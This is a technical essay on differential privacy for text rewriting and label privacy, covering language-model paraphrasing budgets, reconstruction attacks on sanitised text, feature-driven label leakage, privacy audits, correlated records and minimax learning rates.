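The noise misleads an attacker who has only seen clean text. An attacker who knows the algorithm can train on text sanitised in the same way and then identify authors well, even when most of the sentiment is gone. Since the algorithm is public, the second attacker is the one to plan for.

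### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can rewrite a whole letter, changing its length and word order. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token j in its vocabulary a score u_j, and picks token j with probability

exp(u_j/T) / Σ_k exp(u_k/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Higher temperatures make the choice more random.

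This ordinary sampling step can serve as the randomiser if the scores are limited to a range from b₁ to b₂. Replacing the private letter with another can then change any score by at most b₂ − b₁. The numerator changes by a factor of at most e^((b₂−b₁)/T), and so does the sum in the denominator. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, so each token has

ε = 2(b₂ − b₁)/T.

The model processes the private letter again for every token it generates, so a rewrite of n tokens has a total ε of 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T. Unlike the word-level figure, this is an ordinary ε that applies to any pair of letters.

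The total ε is also very large. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10 and the rewrite has 150 tokens. At a temperature of 1.5, ε is 13 per token and 2,000 in total. Reducing the total to 8 would take a temperature of 375, at which no token is more than 1.03 times as likely as any other, so the output is a string of random tokens. This much randomness is needed because each letter has to be hidden on its own. A hospital with many letters could instead train a language model privately on all of them and release text that the model generates. Ponomareva and colleagues rate this as the best source of private synthetic text when data and computing power are plentiful.

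Some of the small published values of ε are hard to believe. Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to paraphrase text. They restrict the token scores to between 0 and 1 and report results at ε = 0.05 per token, or T = 20. With those limits, GPT-2 would choose almost evenly among some 50,000 tokens. Yet at that setting, their paraphrases of film reviews were more predictable to a language model than the originals. Their paraphrases of business reviews were less predictable than the originals, but still far more predictable than random tokens would be. The experiment probably did not apply the limits that the privacy proof needs.

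*Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) introduces DP-Prompt, which asks an existing model to paraphrase the text. With ChatGPT at a temperature of 1.5, a sentiment classifier did as well on the paraphrased film reviews as on the originals. The attacker's score for identifying the author fell by 54% when the attacker had trained on unparaphrased text, but by only 10% when the attacker had trained on paraphrases.

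ChatGPT did not expose its scores, so nobody could clip them. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) points out that unclipped scores have no upper limit in theory, which makes the sensitivity infinite. Utpala and colleagues reply that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the scores are always bounded in practice. This is true, but the bound is too loose to help much. The 16-bit numbers in their tests of open models range from about −65,500 to 65,500, which at T = 1.5 allows an ε of about 175,000 per token. Utpala and colleagues also acknowledge that sending private documents to ChatGPT's provider defeats the purpose of the local model. The open models, which a hospital could run itself, preserved sentiment less well.

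Clipping reduces accuracy somewhat. With one open model at T = 0.75, it lowered the sentiment score from 0.71 to 0.65 and the author score from 0.53 to 0.45. Sampling only from the 40 highest-scoring tokens, another common setting, removes the guarantee altogether, because a token that is off the list for one letter has probability zero there but may have a positive probability for another letter.

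Utpala and colleagues warn that a paraphrase may conceal the writer's style and still repeat a postcode or bank details. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a review whose writer asks readers not to share their name or email address. DP-Prompt returned the review almost word for word at a total ε of 1,000 and produced gibberish at ε = 10. A newer method, DP-ST, reduced it to "I have used it" at a total ε of 1,000.

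Li and colleagues compared six rewriting methods by giving an attacker a rewritten text and a list of possible originals, and counting how often the attacker picked the right one. Methods with the same stated ε gave very different results. Li and colleagues suggest using such tests to compare methods, since the theoretical bound can greatly overstate what a real attacker learns. That seems sensible for ranking methods, but a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a better attack might succeed.

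*Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (2026) finds that, at every privacy level tested, models that fill gaps using the words on both sides produce text that stays closer to human style than models that paraphrase from left to right.

### How much of the original can an attacker recover?

Adding noise to each word separately leaves a gap in protection, because the surrounding words still carry information about the original. Suppose a sanitised letter says that a patient injects insulin before meals to control her "trombone". A reader can guess from the rest of the sentence, without using the embedding, that the original word was probably "diabetes".

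Tong, Chen and colleagues measured how many words an attacker can restore (*On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, 2024). They tested two methods, SanText+ and CusText+, which replace sensitive words with others of similar meaning. The attacker knew the method and had 1,000 sentences of the same kind as the 20,000 private ones. On film reviews sanitised with CusText+ at ε = 4 per word, the attack recovered 50% of the sensitive words, close to their estimated limit of 52.5% for any attacker.

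Context added little to that result. With slightly more background text, an attack that looked at each word alone recovered 50.6%, and one that also used the surrounding words recovered 50.8%. At ε = 4, the replacement word alone reveals most of the recoverable information about the original word. But in another test at ε = 2, where the replacements were noisier, context raised the estimated limit by 30%.

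Large language models are better at using context. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, found that these models could restore private content in sanitised prompts after seeing example pairs. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, tested four word-level methods on reviews, emails and posts from a mental health forum. They gave every document in a dataset the same total budget, and the totals they used ranged from 7 to about 6,100.

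The next table shows their results for SanText+ on 17,295 Yelp reviews by ten authors, with a total ε of 208 per review. Similarity measures how close a text's meaning is to the original's, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Text | Similarity | Author identified, attacker trained on originals | Author identified, attacker trained on processed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| Sanitised | 0.42 | 43% | 83% |
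| Restored by GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 33% | 69% |
| Restored by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 58% | 79% |

Both models recovered a good deal of the meaning. They are now far behind the best models, so a current one would probably recover more. GPT-4o mini also made the authors harder to identify, presumably because it rewrote the reviews in its own style.

Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend that data holders run the restoration themselves and release the result. The output reads better, and the formal guarantee still holds because rewriting sanitised text is post-processing. But the model works from a few example pairs of original and sanitised texts. A hospital would have to take these examples from public text, because if it used its own letters, the step would no longer be post-processing. A rewrite may also hide who wrote a letter while making its subject clearer, which is a problem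 if the diagnosis is what needs protecting.

*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* proposes another defence, which randomises each character separately. It relies on a language model being able to restore common words from their context, but not sensitive ones such as names and numbers. At ε = 5.5, language models restored about 70% of the ordinary words and fewer than 20% of the sensitive ones. A second attempt at restoration did not recover significantly more.

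This looks promising for account numbers and unusual surnames. However, a ten-letter name at an ε of 5.5 per character has a total ε of 55, which is a very weak guarantee, so the evidence that the name is protected comes from the tests rather than the theorem. The method would protect the hospital's letters less, because a model that can repair ordinary words will also repair "diabetes".

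## What can still be inferred about a person after randomisation?

Protecting every feature of a photograph or a letter destroys most of its content, so many data holders randomise only the labels. Label differential privacy compares two versions of a patient's row with the same features but different labels. One of those versions may almost never occur. For example, diabetes raises blood sugar, so a diabetic patient would have had different test results if she had been healthy.

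*Label differential privacy and private training data release* (Busa-Fekete, Munoz Medina and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that features are fixed and public. It treats a person's features as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the label, and shows that under that assumption, flipping the labels and releasing the true features can give an arbitrarily weak guarantee.

### One row with a revealing test result

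Suppose 10% of the hospital's patients have diabetes, and a blood test reads high for 90% of them and for 1% of everyone else. The hospital publishes the test results unchanged and randomly flips the diabetes labels at ε = 1, so each label has a 73% chance of staying correct.

A diabetic patient produces the row "high, diabetic" with probability 0.90 × 0.731, or about 66%. A patient without diabetes produces it with probability 0.01 × 0.269, or about 0.27%. A diabetic patient is therefore about 245 times as likely to produce the row, although e^ε is only 2.7.

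| Test result | Released label | Likelihood ratio | Chance of diabetes, from the test alone | Chance of diabetes, from the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Diabetic | 245 | 91% | 96% |
| High | Not diabetic | 33 | 91% | 79% |
| Low | Diabetic | 0.27 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Low | Not diabetic | 0.04 | 1.1% | 0.4% |

A patient with a high result probably has diabetes even if her released label reads "not diabetic". Sekiguchi, Takagi and colleagues, in *Label Differential Privacy can Release Unexpected Leakage*, give the similar example of blood pressure and hypertension. They write the likelihood ratio for a released row, with features x and released label ỹ, as a product:

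(P(x | y) / P(x | y′)) × (Pr[ỹ | y] / Pr[ỹ | y′]).

Label differential privacy limits the second factor to e^ε but does not limit the first. If only one in a million healthy patients had a high result, the ratio in the top row of the table would be about 2.4 million.

A stricter definition covers both factors. It requires, for any two labels y and y′ and any set S of outputs,

Pr[M(X, y) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′, y′) ∈ S],

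where X is a random draw from the features of people with label y, and X′ from those of people with label y′. This is Sekiguchi and colleagues' version. The original by Busa-Fekete and colleagues uses Rényi differential privacy, which limits a kind of average of the ratio instead of its maximum.

### Estimating the loss

Busa-Fekete and colleagues also give methods for estimating this privacy loss from data. In principle, a good risk model is enough, because by Bayes' rule the first factor equals the odds of diabetes given the patient's features divided by the odds for the average patient. A high test result gives odds of 10 to 1, and the average odds are 1 to 9, so the factor is 90.

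*On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy* (2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, relates the privacy loss to Jeffreys' divergence, which measures how much the features of the two groups differ. The divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the truth for a patient with diabetes, plus the same average for a patient without it. It is 6.0 for the blood test. The flipped labels add only 0.9 at ε = 1, so the hospital is randomising the less informative part of the row.

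The paper suggests using this relationship to choose which features to publish. The hospital could leave out the blood test, but would then lose its best predictor of diabetes. According to the paper, the guarantee is strong exactly where no good classifier exists, which is awkward for a data holder who publishes data so that others can train one.

### Replacing some rows with synthetic ones

Busa-Fekete and colleagues propose replacing some training examples with synthetic ones. They show that this offers a much better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than noisy labels alone, provided the synthetic data are realistic in a sense they quantify. Their experiments support the analysis.

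Realistic replacement features make a patient's true label harder to infer. In a simplified scheme, the hospital flips labels as before and keeps the whole row if the label is unchanged. If the label flips, the hospital replaces the patient's features with new ones typical of the new label. A diabetic patient produces the row "high, diabetic" with probability 0.731 × 0.90, and any other patient produces it with probability 0.269 × 0.90. The 0.90 for the test result cancels out, so the ratio falls from 245 to 2.7.

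If the generator gave only 45% of its invented diabetic patients a high result, the ratio would be 5.4. If it never produced a high result, every "high, diabetic" row would be genuine and the ratio would be infinite. A generator trained on the patients' records also needs its own privacy protection.

This scheme protects a patient only from people who don't know her features. Her true features appear in the file only if her label survived, so anyone who recognises her row knows the label is correct. Sekiguchi and colleagues state that any randomiser that meets the stricter definition also satisfies ordinary label differential privacy, but this scheme is a counterexample. A hospital therefore needs both guarantees if it is worried about attackers who know a patient's features as well as those who don't.

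### An attacker can be accurate without learning anything from the labels

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) defend label differential privacy against this criticism in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* They start from an attack that seems to prove the critics right, in which the attacker runs a model trained with label privacy on the public features of the training examples and uses its predictions as guesses of the private labels.

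On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, this attack recovered 86.9% of the private labels from a model trained using RRWithPrior with priors learned from other data. On MNIST, it recovered 96.2% from a similar model with priors from the same kind of data. Both figures are very high for such a small ε.

Wu and colleagues prove that no ε above zero can limit the accuracy of such attacks. Their proof uses data in which one feature determines the label. This would be the case at the hospital if half of its 10,000 patients had a high test result and exactly those patients had diabetes. At ε = 0.1, the hospital would flip about 47.5% of the labels, but taking the majority label within each half would still recover all 10,000 true labels with more than 99.9% probability.

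The CIFAR-10 model classified 87.6% of new images correctly, compared with 86.9% of its training images. It could label pictures of trucks because it had learned what trucks look like, and it would have done about as well on any one picture without training on that picture's label.

Wu and colleagues therefore measure an attacker's advantage, which is the attacker's accuracy minus that of the best guess from the features alone. They assume the baseline attacker knows how likely each label is given the features. In the blood test example, the best guess from the test alone is "diabetic" for a high result and "not diabetic" for a low one, which is right 98.1% of the time. As the table above shows, none of the flipped labels changes that guess, so the attacker's advantage at ε = 1 is zero.

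They prove that under ε-label DP the advantage is at most

1 − 2/(1 + e^ε),

which is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 at ε = 1 and 76 at ε = 2. The proof imagines replacing one patient's label with a fixed value before the randomiser runs. An attacker who sees the resulting output has learned nothing from the true label and cannot beat the baseline. Differential privacy ensures that the replacement changes the probability of a correct guess by no more than the bound. With two labels the bound is loose. If both are equally likely, the best attacker at ε = 1 is right 73% of the time instead of 50%, an advantage of 23 points.

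Wu and colleagues also tested the attack on a million advertising records from Criteo, where about 97% of people did not click. Predicting "no click" for everyone is about 97% accurate, so they gave clicks and non-clicks equal total weight, which lowers that strategy's score to 50%. Their best model scored 67.6% on new data, which they used as the baseline. The attack barely beat this baseline at ε = 8 and fell below it at ε = 2.

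This result offers limited reassurance because, at ε = 2 and below, none of the private models predicted clicks better than a constant guess, so they contained little information to leak. The attack was also simple and used only the trained model. If the data holder publishes the randomised labels, an attacker can use each person's randomised label directly.

### It matters where the attacker got the features

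Wu and colleagues argue that leakage in absolute terms should not count as a privacy violation. *On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy* attributes the leakage to the public release of the features. The disagreement is largely about which baseline to use, and the right baseline depends on what the attacker knew before the release.

In Dwork and Roth's smoking example, the insurer already knew that the man smoked. An advertising company is in the same position if it holds its users' features and receives only the noisy labels. Any inference it makes from those features relies on patterns in the population and would succeed without the person's label. Wu and colleagues' baseline seems right for this case.

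The hospital's case is different because the hospital itself publishes the test results. Someone who finds a patient's row, as Sweeney found the governor's, learns her test result from the release and can then infer that she has diabetes. This inference depends on her record being in the release, even if her label is left out. The hospital has therefore disclosed information that can harm her, even if it calls the features public.

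Wu and colleagues note that an attacker who does not know the features can guess only 10% of CIFAR-10 labels correctly, while one who knows them can guess more than 80%. They prove that full differential privacy limits how much an attacker can improve on what they could guess without the features, but label differential privacy does not.

Sekiguchi and colleagues use another baseline, an attacker who sees the flipped label but none of the features. In the hospital example at ε = 1, that attacker's best strategy is to always guess "not diabetic", which is right 90% of the time. Publishing the test results raises this to 98.1%, so what they call the unexpected leakage is 8.1 points. In their experiments, label privacy usually gave more accurate models than adding noise to the whole record, for the same total leakage. When the features were strongly related to the label, however, noise on the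 whole record did better than label privacy at ε = 0.1. Reducing ε further could not help much there, because most of the leakage came from the features.

### Average leakage and worst cases

An audit measures how much a particular release reveals on particular data. *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2024) proposes two measures. Both compare an attacker who sees the features and the protected labels with one who sees only the features.

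The additive measure is the difference in accuracy, as in Wu and colleagues' work. For yes/no labels and randomised response, they derive it exactly. If a person's true probability of a positive label is η, and π = 1/(1 + e^ε) is the probability of a flip, the additive advantage is

min(η, 1 − η) − π,

or zero if this is negative. At ε = 1, π is 27%. A patient with a 50% risk of diabetes has an additive leakage of 23 points, one with a 30% risk has 3 points, and one with a 10% risk has none. On one of their datasets, the average at ε = 1 was only 0.00095, or about a tenth of a percentage point, far below the general bound of 46 points.

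An attacker can learn something about a person even when the additive advantage is zero. If a patient with a 10% risk of diabetes has the released label "diabetic", her apparent risk rises to 23%. The attacker would still guess "not diabetic", so the attacker's accuracy stays the same, but an insurer might well raise her premium.

The multiplicative measure of this change is the log of the odds after seeing the protected labels minus the log of the odds before. Under ε-label DP, its size is at most ε. Under randomised response with two labels, its size is exactly ε for every person, whether the odds rise or fall, so the hospital cannot expect the real figure to be lower than the theoretical limit.

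Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues used these measures to compare randomised response with label aggregation, which Google and Apple have used for advertising data. Aggregation puts people into random groups, called bags, and publishes everyone's features along with the share of positive labels in each bag. It adds no noise and has no ε.

Suppose the hospital used bags of eight patients, each with a 10% risk of diabetes. About 43% of the bags would contain no diabetic patient, and the published share of zero would reveal all eight labels. The multiplicative measure would be infinite for every patient in those bags. Yet the additive advantage would be only about 0.01 percentage points, because an attacker would have guessed "not diabetic" for nearly everyone anyway. A bag in which all eight patients were diabetic would be very rare, but a company with billions of bags should expect such cases.

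*Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (2024) tested the methods on two real datasets: Higgs, where the two labels are about equally common, and KDD12, where one is rare. It used a model trained without privacy to estimate each person's probability of a positive label. For models of similar quality, randomised response and aggregation had similar additive leakage, but randomised response had the lowest multiplicative leakage of all the methods. The difference was larger on KDD12, where many bags contain only one kind of label. Adding noise to the aggregates removed the infinite values of multiplicative leakage but still gave a worse trade-off on this measure than randomised response.

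### Auditing a trained model without changing its data

These measures require the auditor to calculate how likely each output is for each possible label. This is easy for randomised response but impractical for a complicated training procedure. Other audits insert artificial examples with random labels into the training set and check whether the model has memorised them. This test is fair, but it alters the data that a working system learns from.

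Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, avoid both problems. Their method, developed at Meta, leaves the training data alone and plays a guessing game after training:

1. The company trains its model on the real records as usual.
2. For each record in the audit, the auditor draws an alternative label from a second model, the proxy, which predicts labels from the features.
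3. The auditor tosses a coin and shows the attacker either the real label or the alternative, along with the features.
4. The attacker uses the trained model to guess which of the two it is, and may decline to guess.

If the model has memorised nothing about individual labels and the proxy is accurate, the attacker is right half the time. Under ε-DP the attacker is right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, so a high success rate sets a lower bound on ε. If an attacker made many guesses and got 80% right, ε would be at least about 1.4, before accounting for chance. Kalemaj and colleagues report lower bounds that hold with 95% confidence.

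The option to decline is important when one label is rare. If 3% of people click, the real label and the alternative are the same about 94% of the time, and no attacker can tell them apart in those cases. The attacker therefore concentrates on records where the displayed label is unlikely under the proxy. For example, if the displayed label is "click" and its probability is 5% under the proxy but 40% under the trained model, it is probably the real label.

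The proxy has to match the true label distribution closely. Otherwise the attacker can recognise an alternative label as implausible, and the audit overstates the leakage. Kalemaj and colleagues prove a version of their bound that allows for a gap of up to τ between the two distributions. Because τ is hard to estimate, they recommend setting it to zero if the proxy is the best model anyone could reasonably train, since an attacker with no better model could not exploit the gap.

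For Criteo, the proxy was trained on one day of data and the audited model on the next. For CIFAR-10, each was trained on half of the training images. A company that updates its model regularly could use an earlier version as the proxy instead of training a separate one. The next table shows the range of measured values across several methods, including RRWithPrior, ALIBI and PATE.

| Stated ε | Measured ε, CIFAR-10 | Measured ε, Criteo |
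|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 2.13–2.53 | 1.31–1.60 |
| 10 | 1.86–2.22 | not tested |
| 8 | not tested | 1.26–1.48 |
| 4 | not tested | 1.04–1.28 |
| 2 | not tested | 0.52–0.75 |
| 1 | 0.43–0.90 | 0.34–0.61 |
| 0.1 | not tested | 0.06 |

The model in the top row was trained without any privacy protection and has no finite ε, but the audit measured only about 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on Criteo. A measured value of 1.4 for a model with a stated ε of 8 is therefore weak evidence of safety, since the audit gives much the same result for an unprotected model. The audit can show that a model leaks more than its developer claims, but not that it leaks little.

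Kalemaj and colleagues say the gap arises partly because the attacker sees only the finished model's predictions, not the intermediate steps of training. A standard attack that compares the model's errors with those of a reference model gave similar results, so the new game probably isn't the cause.

In an audit of randomised response on a million synthetic records with 2, 5 and 10 classes, the measured leakage was close to the true leakage for ε between 1 and 4. For smaller ε, the audit overstated the leakage because the attacker guessed on only 0.1% of the records, and more guesses corrected this. An audit of this kind can therefore detect nearly all of the leakage if the attack is good enough.

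### Relatives, repeat visits and outbreaks

Wu and colleagues' bound assumes that one patient's label is independent of everyone else's, which is not true of infectious disease. Suppose an infection has reached either all 100 patients on a ward or none of them, with equal probability, and the hospital randomises their labels at ε = 0.1. An attacker who takes a majority vote of the randomised labels is right about 69% of the time, which is 19 points better than a coin toss, while the bound for independent labels is 5 points.

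Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala made a general argument of this kind in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011). A useful release must help people distinguish between some states of the world, such as an outbreak and no outbreak. If an attacker believes that a particular man is ill in one of those states and healthy in the other, the same release reveals his diagnosis. No method can therefore be both useful and private against every attacker, and any promise of privacy depends on assumptions about how the data arise. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) likewise disputes the widespread belief that differential privacy protects individuals strongly whatever the distribution of the data. It gives a quantitative example in which a differentially private mechanism leaks a great deal about single entries because they are correlated.

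Differential privacy limits only what a person's own record adds to a release. As an example with related records, suppose that either all five members of a family have a hereditary disease or none does, and that an attacker initially believes there is a 1% chance that they have it. The hospital randomly flips each label at ε = 1.

If all five released labels read "ill", the attacker's belief rises to 60%. If one man had withheld his record and the other four labels still read "ill", it would have risen to 36%. Including his record multiplied the odds by only 2.7, consistent with the guarantee. Most of the increase in the attacker's belief came from his relatives' records, so he could not have prevented it by withholding his own.

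This answer is consistent, but it will not satisfy a family that wants to keep its disease secret. Kifer and Machanavajjhala later proposed Pufferfish, a framework in which the data holder lists the facts to protect and the ways in which the data might plausibly be related. The guarantee covers those relationships only if the data holder has described them correctly. Group privacy already covers several rows from one patient, so repeat visits can be handled without Pufferfish.

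Correlated attributes in a person's record may reveal less about each other than they would in the worst case. *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (2025) measured how much one noisy attribute reveals about another when each person randomises their own data. K-class randomised response leaked the most of five mechanisms, and its leakage rose with ε before levelling off. But most leakage values were close to zero across four datasets, including census records and photographs of celebrities. The paper concludes that dividing ε equally among correlated attributes often adds unnecessary noise.

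That conclusion is risky for the hospital because most pairs of attributes in a census are only loosely related, unlike a blood test and the disease it detects. Leakage can also be low for most pairs but severe for one. A study of attributes within a record also doesn't show how much relatives reveal about each other. For a hereditary disease, the hospital could treat each family as one privacy unit, but it would have to know who is related to whom and add much more noise for the same stated ε.

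## How many more examples does a learner need after randomisation?

A hospital can make up for some of the noise it adds by including more patients. If it only wants to count diabetic patients, it needs more by a fixed factor, such as 4.7 randomised labels to replace each true one at ε = 1. A model that predicts risk needs something like a separate count for every kind of patient. The number of extra patients it needs depends on how many features there are and whether the hospital randomises those too.

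Theorists use minimax rates to describe how many more examples a learner needs after randomisation. A learning method's worst-case error is its error on the population that suits it worst, within some family of possible populations. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve, and the minimax rate is how fast it falls as the number of records N grows. The error here is the excess risk. If the best possible predictor misclassifies 10% of patients and a trained model misclassifies 13%, the excess risk is 3 percentage points. The rates omit constant factors, so they can show how much more data it takes to halve the excess risk, but not what the excess risk is.

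### Smoothness, margin and dimension

In *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) derive minimax rates for families of populations described by three numbers. One is the dimension d, the number of features.

The smoothness β describes how quickly the label probabilities can change as patients' features change. If two patients' features are a distance r apart, their probabilities of having diabetes differ by at most a constant times r^β. At β = 1, halving the distance halves the largest possible difference. A smaller β allows more abrupt changes.

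The margin γ describes how rarely a patient's two most likely labels have nearly equal probabilities. The share of patients for whom these probabilities differ by less than t is at most a constant times t^γ. At γ = 0, this rules out nothing, so near-ties may be common. At γ = 1, halving t halves the limit.

Zhao and colleagues also assume that the density of patients never falls below some minimum anywhere in the feature space, which they call "quite strong". Under these assumptions, the excess risk falls in proportion to the following expressions for ε up to about 1:

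| What the data holder randomises | Rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | N^(−β(γ+1)/(2β+d)) |
| Labels, locally | (Nε²)^(−β(γ+1)/(2β+d)) |
| Whole records, locally | (Nε²)^(−β(γ+1)/(2β+2d)) |
| Only the trained model, centrally | N^(−β(γ+1)/(2β+d)) + (εN)^(−β(γ+1)/(β+d)) |

Randomising labels locally replaces N with Nε², so ε = 0.1 takes about 100 times as many records as ε = 1. But the exponent stays the same, and each further improvement costs the same multiple of the data as it would without privacy. Randomising whole records also changes the exponent. With β = 1 and γ = 0, halving the excess risk takes this many times the data:

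| Features | True data, or labels randomised locally | Whole records randomised locally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 5 | 128 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 4.2 million |
| 20 | 4.2 million | 4.4 trillion |

With ten features, 10,000 fully randomised records at ε = 1 are only about as useful as 150 true ones, if the constants are similar. A wider margin helps a lot. At γ = 1 and d = 10, halving the excess risk takes 64 times as much data with randomised labels and 2,048 times as much with randomised records.

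### Where the exponents come from

A simple classifier explains these rates. It divides the feature space into cubes of side h and predicts the most common label in each cube. The risks of patients in the same cube differ by up to about h^β, and smaller cubes reduce this error. But a cube holds about Nh^d patients, and if their labels are randomly flipped, the random error in the cube's share of diabetic patients is about 1/(ε√(Nh^d)), which grows as h shrinks. The best h makes the two errors equal, which gives an error of (Nε²)^(−β/(2β+d)).

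The margin then multiplies the exponent by γ + 1. An error of size t in the estimated probabilities can change the prediction only for patients whose best label leads by less than about t. These patients make up at most a constant times t^γ of all patients, and each wrong prediction adds at most about t to the risk.

If the hospital has to hide the features as well, it can't reveal which cube a patient is in. In *Classification under local differential privacy*, Berrett and Butucea (2019) have each person send a noisy number for every cube. Each cube's total then includes noise from all N people, which adds up to about √N/ε, although only Nh^d of them belong there. Dividing the noise by Nh^d gives an error of 1/(ε√N·h^d) in the cube's share, and setting this equal to h^β gives the denominator 2β + 2d.

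They prove that no ε-DP method of randomising one record at a time has a better rate when β is at most 1 and βγ is at most d. This includes methods in which each person's randomiser depends on what earlier people sent. Their classifier also approaches the best possible one for any population if h shrinks slowly enough, so local privacy slows learning but doesn't prevent it. But the constants left out of the rate can be large. Their Laplace noise has a scale of 2^(d+1)/ε, which is 2,048 for ten features at ε = 1.

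Some apparent improvements come from a weaker guarantee. In *Faster Learning under Relaxed Local Differential Privacy*, Butucea, Tang and Taupin (2026) estimate how a sensitive number is distributed in a population. They require only that changing a person's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most α. With their noise, estimates converge faster than ε-DP allows, but the noise does not satisfy ε-DP for any ε. Their condition is equivalent to (ε,δ)-DP with ε = 0 and δ = α. At α = 0.1, it would allow a randomiser to publish a tenth of the records in full.

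### Why label privacy barely helps in the central model

In the central model, a trusted hospital counts the true labels in each cube and adds noise once to each count. The noise is about 1/ε instead of √N/ε, so it changes the cube's share by about 1/(εNh^d). This produces the second term in the central rate, which falls faster than the first as N grows.

Changing a patient's label affects the counts in one cube, but changing the whole record can move the patient to another cube and affect the counts in two. So to protect features as well as labels, the hospital only has to halve the ε it uses for each cube, and doubling the number of records makes up for that. In the local model, by contrast, the patient has to hide which of all the cubes they are in. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) finds a similar contrast for estimating the shares of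 several categories, where central privacy has almost no effect on accuracy in large samples.

Zhao and colleagues describe the central privacy term as negligible for large N, but with ten features, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, it becomes smaller than the ordinary sampling term only when N exceeds a trillion, ignoring constants. Below that, the two terms are similar in size, so privacy roughly doubles the excess risk.

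### Choosing a simpler model

These rates are slow in high dimensions because the learner assumes only that the relationship is smooth. A researcher can instead aim for the best model in a fixed family, such as logistic regression with bounded coefficients, though even that model may be poor. The excess risk relative to the best model in the family falls as 1/√N regardless of the number of features, so four times the data halves it.

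The number of examples needed still depends on the number of classes, K. For convex losses, such as the logistic loss, Ghazi and colleagues proved in 2021 that plain randomised response on N examples gives an excess risk of order K/(ε√N) when ε is at most 1. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Optimization with Local Label Differential Privacy*, reduce this to √K/(ε√N), so the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to K instead of K². They also prove that no ε-DP method of randomising labels locally can do better when N is large. When ε exceeds ln K, which is 4.6 for 100 classes, the rate is the same as without privacy.

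Their method releases a random set of labels for each patient. The set includes the true label with probability 1/2 and each other label with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). With 100 diagnoses and ε = 1, each patient's set would contain about 27 diagnoses, and half of the sets would omit the true one. As with RAPPOR, the training software has to support such sets.

### Numerical labels and long tails

For numerical labels within a fixed range, Zhao and colleagues find that the squared error falls as (Nε²)^(−2β/(2β+d)) when only the labels are randomised locally, and as (Nε²)^(−2β/(2β+2d)) when whole records are. As with classification, the exponent changes only when the features are randomised.

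Labels without a fixed range, such as the length of a hospital stay, are harder to learn from. Most stays are short, but a few last for months. Suppose the hospital knows only that the average of |Y|^p is below some limit, where Y is the length of stay. At p = 2, this means roughly that the variance is finite, and larger values of p rule out more extreme stays. Without privacy, a finite variance is enough for the usual rate.

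With local privacy, the hospital must clip each stay at a maximum T before adding Laplace noise. The best T rises with the amount of data, so the noise in each label rises too. If the hospital randomises just the labels, the squared error from privacy falls only as (Nε²)^(−2β(p−1)/(2pβ+d(p−1))).

The next table shows how many times as much data a learner needs to halve the squared error when β = 1 and d = 10. The last row covers only the error that privacy adds.

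| Setting | Labels in a fixed range | Heavy-tailed labels, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 64 | 64 |
| Labels randomised locally | 64 | 128 |
| Whole records randomised locally | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Central model, privacy term | 45 | 64 |

### What averages cannot teach

Randomising whole records locally makes some rules practically impossible to learn. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) identifies these rules by comparing local privacy with the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced to study learning from noisy data. In that model, a learner can obtain only averages over the population, such as the share of patients who are over 60 and diabetic, and has no access to individual examples. Each average may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ.

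A learner can answer any such query from locally randomised data. Each person computes their own value and, if it lies between −1 and 1, adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε. At ε = 1, averaging the replies of about 90,000 people gives a standard error of 0.01.

Conversely, someone who can only ask for averages can imitate the locally randomised records that a learner uses. They run the randomiser on a dummy patient to get a candidate output. By ε-DP, the probability of this output for a random real patient is within a factor of e^ε of its probability for the dummy. They estimate the real probability with a statistical query and use the estimate to decide whether to keep the candidate or try again. On average, they need at most about 2e^ε attempts to get an output with almost the same distribution as a real patient's.

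A class of rules is therefore learnable from polynomially many locally randomised records if and only if it is learnable from polynomially many averages. The polynomials are in the number of features, among other quantities.

Parity functions fail this test. Suppose a disease occurs exactly when a patient has an odd number of mutations from some secret set. If mutations are independent and each has a 50% chance of occurring, knowing which mutations a patient has doesn't help predict the disease unless you know about every mutation in the set. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all possible patients, so the answer to almost any query is nearly the same whichever rule is true. With 100 possible mutations, even ten billion queries, each answered to within one part in ten billion, are not enough to learn the rule.

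The number of records needed to learn parity grows in proportion to the number of features d in the central model, but exponentially in d in the local model. *On Distributed Differential Privacy and Counting Distinct Elements* (2020) describes this gap as the first exponential separation between the two models. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited computing time, almost anything learnable can be learned from a polynomial number of records under central privacy.

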